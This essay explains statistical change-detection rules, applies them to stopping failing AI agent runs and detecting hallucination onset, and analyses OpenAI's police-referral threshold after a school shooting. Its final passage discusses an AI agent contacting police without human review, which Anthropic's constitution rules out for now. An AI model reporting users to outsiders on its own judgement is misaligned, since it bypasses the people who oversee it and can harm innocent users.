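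*Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (Tajer and Heydari, 2026) maximises the chance of acting within a fixed number of readings after danger begins. T. Bojdecki first posed this kind of problem. Moustakides later solved the case in which the agent must act on the first dangerous reading, where the best rule is Shewhart's chart. Tajer and Heydari extend the solution to longer deadlines.

Their rule uses a shortened version of the Shiryaev–Roberts sum. For a window of eight readings, it adds up the likelihood ratios for a danger that began with this reading, the one before, and so on back to seven readings ago, which makes eight possible onsets. It leaves out earlier onsets because the time to act on them has passed. If W is the value of this sum when the rule commits, then:

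average chance of committing within the window = average W in safe conditions / mean time to false alarm

The average is over dangers that begin at random moments while the monitor is running. With a window of two readings, W reaches its maximum, 4 + 4 × 4 = 20, after two cues in a row. A rule that waits for two cues in a row runs for an average of 30 readings before a false alarm, so it commits in time for 20/30, or 67%, of dangers. No rule with as few false alarms can do better, because W never exceeds 20.

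By the same reasoning, W can't exceed 4 + 4² + … + 4⁸ = 87,380 for the window of eight. If the kitchen monitor may give a false alarm only once in 27 days, or about 2.3 million readings, no rule can commit in time for more than 3.8% of dangers. A designer who wants both fast action and so few false alarms needs better evidence.

The exact rule compares W with a threshold that depends on the most recent readings, because evidence still inside the window also makes waiting for the next reading more valuable. Computing that threshold soon becomes impractical as the window grows. But Tajer and Heydari prove that a constant threshold works almost as well when false alarms are rare and the window is comfortably longer than the shortest possible average delay, given by ln(mean time to false alarm) / information rate.

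The new rule's advantage over CUSUM depends on the signal. With noisy measurements whose average rises by one standard deviation, a window of two and a mean time to false alarm of about 20, the new rule succeeded in 45.5% of cases at the worst simulated onset time, compared with 45.2% for Shewhart's chart and 43.2% for CUSUM. The gap was much larger when the danger made the measurements less variable, so that no single reading could be very strong evidence. As the limit on false alarms tightened, CUSUM's success rate fell to almost zero, while the new rule still detected a substantial share of the dangers.

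### When the best rule waits until the end

Under a rule that counts every commitment inside the window as equally good, a monitor has no reason to hurry. Suppose it knows that the pan, if dangerous, will ignite in exactly five seconds. It loses nothing by taking its four remaining readings first, and doing so might save the dinner. Four empty readings would bring the probability of danger below the 1% threshold unless it was already above 72%, and even then the monitor gains nothing by acting early. If the pan could instead ignite at any time in those five seconds, the same monitor should act at a 2.5% probability of danger.

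*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for tests that may stop at any time. However long such a test runs, its probability of acting when there is no danger must stay below a limit, α. The designer assigns a reward to each possible stopping time, and the best test maximises the expected reward when the danger is real. With a hard deadline, the reward is 1 for acting at or before the T-th reading and 0 for acting later.

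The best test then starts from the ordinary fixed-sample test on all T readings. That test divides the possible complete streams of readings into those that justify acting and those that don't, and uses all of α. In the sequential version, the agent can act early only if the readings so far guarantee that the complete stream will justify acting.

Gaussian measurements can take any value, so the remaining ones could always change the verdict. Suppose the test takes 100 measurements that average zero in safe conditions, with a standard deviation of 1, and α is 5%. It acts if they add up to at least 16.4. If the first 99 add up to 30, only a final measurement below −13.6 could change the verdict, and the chance of that in safe conditions is less than one in 10⁴⁰. The exact test checks the evidence after every reading but never commits before the deadline, even in a case like this.

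An agent can commit early when each reading either contains a cue or doesn't. In one of Clerico and colleagues' examples, cues appear in 60% of dangerous readings and 40% of safe ones, and the deadline is 20 readings. Thirteen cues are enough to act, so if the first thirteen readings all contain cues, the agent can act seven readings before the deadline. Most streams take longer, and the test still makes most of its commitments late.

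This extreme patience has little benefit. In the same kind of example, Clerico and colleagues tried a rule called STaR-Bets, which Voráček and Orabona designed for tests with a deadline. It committed substantially earlier than the optimal test and was nearly as likely to commit by the deadline. So a designer who cares at all about speed should reward the agent for committing earlier.

One way to account for a deadline is to make the reward for detecting a danger shrink exponentially with time. Clerico and colleagues derive a simple rule for this case, which treats each reading as if the danger were more visible than it is. An agent following the rule commits sooner, but if the reward shrinks too fast, it misses some dangers altogether, however long it watches. If a danger shifts the readings by a quarter of a standard deviation, the agent can miss it when the time scale of the reward is shorter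 than 32 readings. With a time scale of 60 readings, the agent eventually detects every such danger.

An agent that acts late has not necessarily made a mistake. It may have had enough evidence for some time but lost nothing by waiting, given the objective it was trained or told to pursue. The delay is a mistake if the deadline could have come sooner than the agent allowed for, or if the harm was growing in the meantime. For example, an evaluator who gives a driving model full marks for any braking that avoids a collision can't fault it for braking at the last possible moment. To find out whether the model can brake earlier, the evaluator has to reward earlier braking or make the deadline unpredictable.

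## When the model of danger is wrong or unknown

The kitchen monitor's calculations assume that a cue appears in 80% of dangerous readings and 20% of safe ones. A designer can measure the 20% figure by filming ordinary dinners, but the 80% figure is harder to measure because fires differ and most kitchens have never had one. If these numbers are wrong, an agent can follow the optimal rule exactly and still act far too late or far too often.

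### A danger of unknown strength

A lid over the pan causes trouble for CUSUM, as it did for Wald's test. The table gives the average delay of two CUSUM monitors, one designed for cues in 80% of dangerous readings and the other for cues in 40%. Each gives a false alarm about once every 27 days of watching. The figures in the last column are approximate.

| Actual share of dangerous readings with a cue | Delay if designed for 80%, in readings | Delay if designed for 40%, in readings |
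|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 24 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 110 | 58 |
| 40% | 800 | 108 |

The monitor designed for thick smoke needs ten net cues before it commits. When only 40% of readings contain a cue, its sum falls on average, so it commits only after an unusual run of cues. That takes more than 13 minutes, but the oil ignites within two minutes. The other monitor's sum still rises in these conditions, but it needs eight more readings than the first when the smoke is thick. It is also too slow for the faintest smoke, because the power has to be off within about 90 seconds.

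Statisticians call a rule designed for the hardest case a *robust test*. In *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009) proved that if one pair of distributions is, in a suitable sense, the hardest to tell apart, then CUSUM built for that pair remains optimal in this setting by Lorden's measure. This means that no other rule with as few false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay.

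A monitor can instead estimate the strength of the danger from the readings. The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) method tries every combination of onset and strength and keeps the one that fits best. If six of the last ten readings contain a cue, the best-fitting cue rate for a danger that began ten readings ago is 60%. The log-likelihood ratio is then 3.8, compared with 2.8 for a monitor that assumes 80%.

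Safe readings also get more chances to resemble some danger or other, so the GLR needs a higher threshold. Unnikrishnan and colleagues simulated noisy measurements whose average rises by between 0.1 and 3 standard deviations when the danger begins. With one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the worst-case delays were:

| Rise, in standard deviations | CUSUM that knows the rise | Robust CUSUM, designed for 0.1 | GLR |
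|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 243 | 496 |
| 0.2 | 112 | 117 | 184 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 56 | 57 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 |

The GLR takes twice as long as necessary on the faintest danger, and the robust test takes twice as long on the strongest one shown. If strong dangers also leave the least time to act, the GLR is the better choice.

The GLR needs much more computing than CUSUM, however, because it generally has to go back over every possible onset after each reading, while CUSUM updates a single number. A designer can limit the search to recent onsets. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) describes a method that needs less computing. It estimates the strength from a window of recent readings and uses the estimate in the ordinary CUSUM update. The best window length depends on the strength of the danger, which the agent doesn't know.

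A robust test can also protect against occasional meaningless readings, such as camera glitches. Unnikrishnan and colleagues allowed up to 5% of readings to come from any distribution, and their robust test limited how far a single reading could move the sum in either direction. It took about 15 readings to detect the danger, compared with 9 for a rule given the exact distributions. When they allowed only 0.5% of stray readings, the robust test took 11.3 readings and the other rule took 10.4.

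### Readings that repeat each other

Suppose a software fault sends each camera reading to the monitor three times, and the monitor treats the copies as independent. It uses CUSUM with a threshold of five net cues. Each real cue now adds three to the sum, so two real cues are enough to cross the threshold. The monitor multiplies the odds of danger by 4⁶ = 4,096, although two cues justify only 4² = 16. If one pan in 1,000 is dangerous, it calculates an 80% probability of danger instead of the correct 1.6%.

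The average delay falls from 7.8 readings to 2.8, but the mean time to false alarm also falls, from 38 minutes to 30 seconds, so cooking a normal dinner is likely to set off the alarm. A designer who knows about the copies can restore the original rule exactly by raising the threshold to 15.

Lingering smoke is harder to deal with, because the monitor needs likelihood ratios that account for the dependence. Xie and colleagues base them on how probable each reading is given the ones before it. For example, suppose these are the chances that the next reading contains a cue:

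| Previous reading | If there is danger | If there is none | Likelihood ratio of a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| cue | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |

Cues still make up 80% of dangerous readings and 20% of safe ones. But a cue that follows another cue now adds much less evidence, and the information rate falls from 0.83 to 0.24 per reading. When false alarms must be rare, detection takes about 3.4 times as long. The monitor that assumed independence was faster only because it overcounted the evidence from consecutive cues.

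A designer without a model of the dependence can raise the threshold instead. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022), which deals with finding a change in a finished record, shows that correlation inflates the variance of the test statistic by a factor of about:

1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

Here ρ₁ is the correlation between neighbouring readings, ρ₂ the correlation between readings two steps apart, and so on. If ρ₁ is 0.5 and the correlation halves with each further step, the factor is 3, as if every reading were counted three times. In simulations, raising the threshold to allow for the correlation kept false positives at or below the intended 5%. Without this adjustment, a detector can be useless. In one simulation in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), an unadjusted detector raised an alarm every time.

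### Harmless changes in the scene

Suppose a kettle boils beside the pan, and its steam causes cues in half the readings. CUSUM compares only two explanations, danger and ordinary cooking. At a threshold of five net cues, the steam sets off a false alarm after an average of 30 readings. Raising the threshold to ten only delays the false alarm to an average of 110 readings.

*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (2019) formalizes this problem. The readings may undergo a harmless change, a critical change or both, at unknown times, and the agent should respond only to the critical one, such as a bearing fault in a motor. The measure of detection delay must then also account for the worst possible timing of the harmless change.

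One simple remedy in the kitchen is to compare danger with steam instead of clear air. A cue then adds ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 to the sum and an empty reading subtracts 0.92, so the sum falls on average while the kettle boils. But the information rate drops to 0.19, so a fire takes about four times as long to detect, even when the kettle is off. A sensor that can tell steam from smoke, such as a thermometer aimed at the pan, would probably be a better solution.

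### Why calibration is not enough

Many agents get their probabilities from a trained model. The model is *calibrated* if, of the cases it gives a 20% chance of danger, 20% are dangerous. An overconfident model makes much the same error as the monitor with tripled readings, because its log-odds are too large. A designer can correct this by comparing the model's past probabilities with what happened. The cost-ratio rule for acting needs calibrated probabilities, but calibration alone doesn't limit false alarms.

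*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which correct estimates still lead to many false alarms. A checker estimates the chance that an AI agent's run will succeed. It correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance and the other 1% a 50% chance. A designer wants to stop at most 1% of the runs that would have succeeded, and so stops every run with less than a 1% chance of success. Out of 10,000 runs, about 50 of the 9,900 stopped runs would have succeeded, as would about 50 of the 100 allowed to continue. The designer has therefore stopped about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

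The 0.5% is the share of unpromising runs that succeed. It differs from the false alarm rate, which is the share of successful runs that the rule stops and also depends on how common success is. Checking after every step can raise the false alarm rate, because each check gives a successful run another chance to look like a failure.

### Evidence that stays valid whenever the agent stops

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that limits false alarms however often the agent checks it. It starts at 1 and can't go below zero. If there is no danger, its average value is at most 1 no matter when the agent decides to stop.

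It works like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and keeps betting that there is danger. If there is none, the odds of each bet are fair or worse, so the gambler can't expect to gain by choosing when to stop. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 1/α coins is then at most α, so the chance of ever reaching 100 coins is at most 1%.

The kitchen monitor can multiply its stake by 4 after a cue and divide it by 4 after an empty reading. If the chance of a cue is c, the average multiplier is 4c + (1 − c)/4, which is at most 1 as long as c is no more than 20%. The designer doesn't need to know c exactly, and c can change from one second to the next. The guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on what fires look like. It requires only that, in a safe kitchen, the next reading has at most a 20% chance of containing a cue, whatever has happened so far. Tripled readings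 violate this condition because a copy of a cue is certain to be a cue.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends the idea to dangers that begin while the agent is watching. The method starts a new e-process at every reading and adds them all up, as the Shiryaev–Roberts rule does with likelihood ratios. It has the same guarantee as that rule, so with a threshold of 1,000, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 readings. A version modelled on CUSUM also has this guarantee.

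A test of the method used the point margins in the games of the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. The test assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points and that the weak team of the early seasons lost by at least one point on average. The method was set to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. It detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

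An agent that doesn't know how strong a danger is can split its stake among several bets. If it splits the stake equally among bets on ten possible strengths, its total is always at least a tenth of what it would have had by putting the whole stake on the best one. Reaching the same threshold then takes at most about (ln 10) / (information rate) extra readings, which is 2.8 for thick smoke and 22 for smoke that shows in 40% of readings. A guarantee that covers many kinds of safe conditions can also slow detection, because a bet that is fair in all of them may grow more slowly than one tailored to the actual kitchen.

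### Stopping AI agents that are going to fail

Sadhuka and colleagues designed E-valuator, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, for AI agents that work through a task in steps. The danger is that the run will end in a wrong answer. A false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. After every step, a *verifier*, which is another model, scores the work so far. E-valuator turns these scores into a stopping rule:

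1. Collect finished runs with their scores, note which ones succeeded, and split them into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a classifier for each step that estimates the odds of failure from all the scores up to that step. Divide by the overall odds of failure to get a likelihood ratio.
3. For each successful run in the second half, find the highest likelihood ratio it ever reached. Set the threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs would cross it.
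4. Stop a new run as soon as its likelihood ratio crosses the threshold.

The classifier takes all the scores together, so it doesn't need to assume they are independent. Using the highest ratio from each run accounts for the repeated checks. If the likelihood ratios were exact, they would form an e-process, and the designer could skip step 3 and safely use 1/α as the threshold. That threshold isn't guaranteed to be safe with estimated ratios, so the method sets the threshold from data and adds a margin for the small sample. To limit false alarms to 5% with the margin that Sadhuka and colleagues use, a designer needs at least 116 successful runs in the second half.

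They tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and exam or research questions. On HotpotQA, with a 40% limit on false alarms, the results were:

| Stopping rule | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier scores | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio, e-process threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Verifier scores, threshold set from data | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

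The rule in the second row used a slightly looser version of the e-process threshold that would still be valid if the ratios were exact. It exceeded its limit on four of the six sets, while E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six. E-valuator also ended failing runs sooner. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, it took 5.5 steps on average with a 30% limit, while every alternative took at least 6.8.

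The savings were less impressive. On MATH, stopping runs early used 84% of the original tokens (word fragments that language models process) and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept 84%. The best result on any set kept 90% of the correct answers with 80% of the tokens. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and a stopping rule can't add information that the scores lack. The guarantee applies only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. If the agent starts to get harder tasks, the designer needs to collect new runs.

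### Detecting where a hallucination begins

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applies change detection to text written by language models. The detector should raise an alarm as soon as possible after the onset of a *hallucination*, a passage that the model has made up. The paper uses RAGTruth, a collection of generated texts in which human annotators have marked hallucinations, and defines onset as the first marked token. The test set has 2,700 texts averaging about 120 tokens, and 943 of them contain at least one hallucination.

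Each token comes with 33 measurements, including statistics of the text and the probability the model assigned to the token. Itkin estimates that these provide 3.5 units of information per hallucinated token, using natural logarithms as for the kitchen. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula for the shortest possible delay gives ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

CUSUM needs each token's log-likelihood ratio, but nobody knows the true joint distribution of the 33 measurements. Itkin therefore trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one token to the next, to tell hallucinated tokens from faithful ones. With enough data, such training moves a model's log-odds towards the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant. Itkin subtracted a constant from the log-odds so that the score is negative on average for faithful tokens and positive for hallucinated ones. The resulting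 *learned CUSUM* adds up these scores and resets the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero.

At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the detectors performed as follows:

| Detector | Onsets caught | Average delay on those caught, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, one token at a time | 31% | 30.8 |
| Decision trees, one token at a time | 40% | 17.9 |
| Recurrent network, alarm on its probability | 30% | 13.4 |
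| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 |

The recurrent detectors caught under a third of hallucination onsets, and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect those. Hallucinated passages last about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often comes after the passage has ended. Itkin also calculates an average delay that includes the misses, counting each as the number of tokens left in the text, and gets 56 to 66 tokens.

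Any alarm after the onset counts as a catch, which inflates the slower detectors' results. In 120-token texts with the onset halfway through, a detector that raised alarms at random, once per 100 tokens on average, would catch about 25% of onsets with an average delay of 27 tokens. The linear model's results are not clearly better than that, but the recurrent network's much shorter delays are harder to attribute to chance.

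Most of the improvement came from judging individual tokens better. Replacing the linear model with decision trees cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding a CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5. Switching from that combination to the recurrent network cut it by 1.9 more, which is within the margin of error.

### Short of evidence

The learned CUSUM takes about nine times as long as the 1.3-token floor. To find out why, Itkin measured how much information its score provides. Let Y be the amount that a token adds to the sum before any reset, and let ω be the number for which e^(ωY) averages 1 on faithful text. Scaling by ω turns the score into a fair bet, as in an e-process. The information rate is ω times the average of Y on hallucinated text. For the learned score, this is 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78 per token. The estimated 3.5 is about 4.5 times as large.

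Rescaling the score can't raise this rate. If every score tripled, ω would fall to a third of its value and the product would stay the same. A more flexible recalibration, which could also change the score's shape, raised the rate by only 12%.

A rate of 0.78 implies a delay of ln(100)/0.78 = 5.9 tokens, but the actual delay was about twice that. The calculation assumes independent scores, but neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94. The usual correction for correlation predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long. That correction applies to long stretches, but the detector usually raises its alarm within the roughly 22 tokens over which the scores stay correlated.

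Itkin then tried to close the gap. In one attempt, Itkin had the language model write each text five more times and measured how far the new versions contradicted the original. This added information to the measurements, but the retrained detector was no faster. Changing the training objective to make the score steadier on faithful text didn't help either. A GLR-type test on the network's 64 internal values did worse, with a delay of 18.1 tokens, because the noise in so many dimensions required a higher threshold.

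The size of the gap is uncertain. The estimate of 3.5 assumes that the 33 measurements are independent and normally distributed. That assumption is poor, since a CUSUM built on it took about 41 tokens, but an estimate that doesn't rely on it gives a similar figure of 2.8. The measurements also overlap from one token to the next, which lowers the true information rate and raises the floor. A higher floor would make the gap smaller, yet Itkin concludes that the real gap is at least as large as the reported one. The formula for the floor is also most accurate when false alarms are rare, and one per 100 tokens is not rare.

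The learned CUSUM detects onsets late because its score rises slowly as evidence accumulates, and lowering its threshold mostly adds errors. Doubling the allowed false alarm rate to one per 50 tokens shortened the delay only from 11.5 tokens to 9.0. It also reduced the share of onsets caught from 24% to 19%, because more alarms came before the onset and counted as misses.

Better use of the measurements might help. On hallucinated text, their spread changes more than their average, but a running sum of scores mainly picks up shifts in the average. Itkin tried a detector that responds to the spread. With a similar delay, it caught 6.5 percentage points more of the onsets than the decision trees did, though only on text from models with downloadable weights.

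A detector may raise an alarm late because it lacked evidence or because it had enough and failed to act on it. An evaluator can tell which by checking the detector's score in the moments before the alarm. If the score was still low when action was needed, the detector needs better evidence. If it was already high, the rule that turns evidence into action is at fault.

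## Reporting a suspected violent plan to the police

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account over messages about violence. It closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It was Canada's deadliest school shooting in almost forty years, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). Either the evidence in June was too weak to justify telling the police, or the rule for deciding when to tell them was at fault.

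### What is established and what is alleged

OpenAI has acknowledged the flag and its decision not to refer the case to the police. It says the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its threshold for a referral.

Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, describes a *Mother Jones* investigation that found the shooter had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. Dupré also accuses OpenAI of trying to conceal advice that ChatGPT gave. Only messages the shooter wrote before OpenAI's decision in June bear on whether it should have called the police then.

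OpenAI's responsibility for the shooting is alleged. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that 30 new suits had been filed over the company's alleged role, and British Columbia sued that same month, September 2026.

Knowing how the case ended makes the June evidence look stronger than it was. Judging the decision fairly requires knowing how many other people wrote similar things that year and harmed nobody.

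### Rare plans among hundreds of millions of users

Nobody has published the figures needed for that comparison, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and 50 of them plan an attack in a given year. A classifier flags 90% of the planners and 1 in 10,000 of the harmless users. Trained staff read the flagged chats and refer 80% of the flagged planners and 1% of the flagged harmless users to the police.

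| Stage | Planning an attack | Harmless | Chance that a person at this stage is planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | 500 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 45 | 50,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Referred after review | 36 | 500 | about 1 in 15 |

If each user has 200 conversations a year, this classifier wrongly flags only one conversation in two million. Still, more than 99.9% of the people it flags are harmless. For half of the people flagged to be actually planning violence, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 11 million.

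With cues as strong as the kitchen monitor's, reaching even odds from a starting probability of 1 in 10 million takes nearly twelve net cues, compared with five from 1 in 1,000.

In this example, review multiplies the odds that a flagged person is planning an attack by 80. But this assumes that the reviewers' 1% error rate holds for people whom the classifier has already flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. If the classifier mistakes a novelist's murder scene for a real plan, a reviewer who reads only that scene may make the same mistake. If reviewers referred 10% of the harmless flags to the police instead of 1%, the police would get 5,000 mistaken referrals, and only about 1 in 140 of the people referred would be planning an attack.

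The number of users planning an attack matters just as much. If there are 500 instead of 50, the chance that a referred person is planning one rises from 7% to 42%, even with the same classifier and reviewers. A company that doesn't know how common such plans are can't tell how strong a reviewed case is, however carefully its staff read it.

### What "credible" and "imminent" measure

In OpenAI's threshold, "credible" concerns the probability that the danger is real, and "imminent" concerns how much time is left. In the theory of deadlines, these trade off against each other, but a rule that requires both separately doesn't allow this. Under such a rule, a near-certain plan for an attack in three months doesn't qualify for a referral.

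Imminence matters because a distant plan leaves time to look again, and because many people who write about violence with no date in mind probably never act. The second reason is about probability, so a reviewer who has already rated a case less credible because it has no date shouldn't also reject it for not being imminent. Imminence can also justify breaking a user's privacy, since a milder response may no longer work in time.

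Police need lead time, so a report can come too late if reviewers wait until an attack is imminent. Suppose reviewers call an attack imminent when it is likely within two days. If review takes half a day and the report takes another three days to reach an officer who can act, every referral will come too late. In practice, a report can pass through more than one agency. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI passed information about a man in Brazil to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

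A company also seldom knows the date of a planned attack, and if the user never mentions one, the attack may never seem imminent. OpenAI stressed in its April post "how quickly violent intent can move from words to action". If that is right, the time between a plan first looking imminent and the attack will often be shorter than the lead time.

OpenAI has since relaxed its evidence requirements. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes an earlier process in which a human reviewer could report a user who posed an imminent threat to others. According to Rijo, by April 2026 the company still referred to an "imminent and credible" risk but no longer required a user to have spelled out a target, means and timing. Reviewers can therefore infer urgency from other signs, which could bring referrals forward considerably or hardly at all, depending on which signs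 they accept.

### Closing the account ends the watch

A company that closes an account and tells nobody takes a mild action against the user and also stops collecting evidence. An agent using Wald's test stops collecting evidence without acting only once it has concluded that there is no danger, but a reviewer may close an account without having reached that conclusion.

Suppose an attack is 999 times as bad as a mistaken referral, so the now-or-never threshold for telling the police is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that a user is planning one. Another month of chats would show further warning signs in 80% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones, but a real attack has a 1 in 8 chance of becoming unpreventable during that month. For simplicity, assume that a referral made in time always prevents the attack and that closing the account has no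 effect on it.

| Choice | Expected loss, in mistaken referrals |
|---|---|
| Refer the user now | 1.0 |
| Close the account and tell nobody | 2.0 |
| Watch for another month, then refer if there are further signs | 0.7 |

Watching is the best choice here, and remains so as long as the chance of being too late is below about 31%. Closing the account without telling the police is the worst choice, and would have to prevent half of all attacks by itself to be as good as a referral.

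The imminence requirement does the most damage when the company closes the user's account. Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense while the company can keep watching, but closing the account gives up the later evidence that would have made waiting worthwhile. The company can then report now or not at all, and only the probability that the plan is real, the harm of failing to report a real plan, and the harm of reporting an innocent person should count. The user can also open another account or move to a different chatbot, where reviewers start again without the history.

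If the account stays open, the chatbot may keep helping someone who is planning an attack. A partial action can reduce that risk while observation continues. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2026 that when a user's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT would share less information that could be misused.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A pause is easier to reverse than a ban, but it also shows the user that the company has noticed. If the user then writes more guardedly, the next reviewer has less evidence.

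The base rate alone can be enough to justify the least burdensome actions. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's new limits on detail about past mass attacks apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking. Most people lose very little if they can't get a reconstruction of a massacre, so OpenAI doesn't need to suspect anyone in particular before withholding one.

Another option is to pass the suspicion to someone who can keep observing. In July 2026, OpenAI began notifying parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. A parent can see the teenager's bedroom, mood and friends, which don't appear in a chat log, so a parent's evidence is more independent of the classifier's than a second reading of the same messages would be.

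### How low the threshold should be

The cost-ratio rule gives a strong argument for reporting more people. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the company should refer many people whom a reviewer would hardly call credible threats. Even the reviewed cases in the example, at 1 in 15, might not sound credible to someone who takes "credible" to mean "more likely than not".

A referral may also be a way to gather more evidence, because police can check whether the person owns guns or has made threats before, and the company can't. In the example, a flagged user has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of planning an attack. If a search of police records turned up something 100 times as common among planners as among harmless people, the chance would rise to about 8%. A mistaken referral does much less harm when officers begin with a quiet records check than when they begin by knocking on the door.

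The company can't control which of these the police do, and the consequences may be serious. In the Brazilian case that Rijo describes, a 36-year-old farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. Authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the child. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, but if the man is innocent, it led to a detention far more harmful than a visit from an officer.

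Police time is limited too. Suppose the police could properly investigate 1,000 people each year, and the company reported everyone it flagged without reviewing them first. The police would reach about 2% of the 50,045 people on the list and, unless they had a way to sort it, fewer than one of the 45 planners on average. With 536 reviewed referrals, they could investigate everyone referred, including the 36 planners among them, so in this example a lower threshold would prevent fewer attacks.

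People may also change what they write if they think they could be reported. Without review, the police would receive 45 planners' names instead of 36. But if a fifth of all planners hid their plans from the chatbot to avoid a report, the number would fall back to 36, even if the police had unlimited time. People who want help with violent thoughts would have the same reason to keep quiet. Some of them might have calmed down during the conversation, and what they wrote could have shown that they were harmless. Nobody has measured how large these effects are for chatbots.

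All of these harms count towards the harm of a mistaken referral. If they made a mistaken referral ten times as harmful, the threshold would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. That would rule out reporting everyone the classifier flags, but a reviewed case with a probability of 1 in 15 would still be well above it. This supports reviewing cases carefully and then applying a fairly low threshold, especially for accounts that the company is about to close. A higher threshold doesn't remove the separate objection about privacy, because in the example staff read the chats of 50,000 harmless people before anyone contacts the police.

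### Learning from 200 referrals

OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a post of 30 October 2026 titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Rijo reports that the company used it to disclose "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter of 2026 and said that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. The company gave no figures for earlier quarters or for arrests or charges. In support, it linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

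A count of referrals doesn't show whether the threshold is too high or too low. Suppose the police told OpenAI that 4 of 200 referrals had involved a real plan. The best estimate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so OpenAI couldn't tell whether its referrals were above or below a 1% threshold on average. Even an accurate average wouldn't show how likely a real plan is in the borderline cases, which are the ones that moving the threshold would affect.

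It is also hard to tell whether a report prevented an attack. If an officer visits someone and no attack follows, the person may have given up a plan or may never have had one. The designer of a kitchen monitor can test it by setting fire to a hundred pans in a laboratory, but no such experiment is possible for reports of suspected violence.

Most of the mistakes that become public are failures to report. After an attack, investigators can look up the attacker's chats, and the public learns that the company missed something. A harmless person who was reported and visited by the police will often be too embarrassed to talk about it. A company that adjusts its reporting threshold after each public failure will therefore tend to lower it, whether or not it was too high.

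Outside pressure also mostly favors reporting. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies to do more to stop people using their services to plan gun violence. District attorneys in New York asked for human review of high-risk conversations and for emergency referrals when warranted, according to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026). OpenAI says it already reviews flagged chats and makes referrals, so the remaining question is when a referral is warranted.

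OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. To be useful for this purpose, the reports would need to include the outcomes of referrals and the results of rechecking a random sample of cases that reviewers decided not to refer. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to particular metrics.

### When the model itself is suspicious

In OpenAI's process, software flags a case and a person decides whether to report it to the police. An AI agent with access to a user's email could write to the police without that person's review. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across the apps their users connect. Users define what the agents may do on their own, and a separate check runs before the agents act.

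In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle be justified in reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without authorisation once it had exhausted other options. For now, however, Anthropic asks Claude to treat this as ruled out. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still voice its concern in the conversation or refuse to continue.

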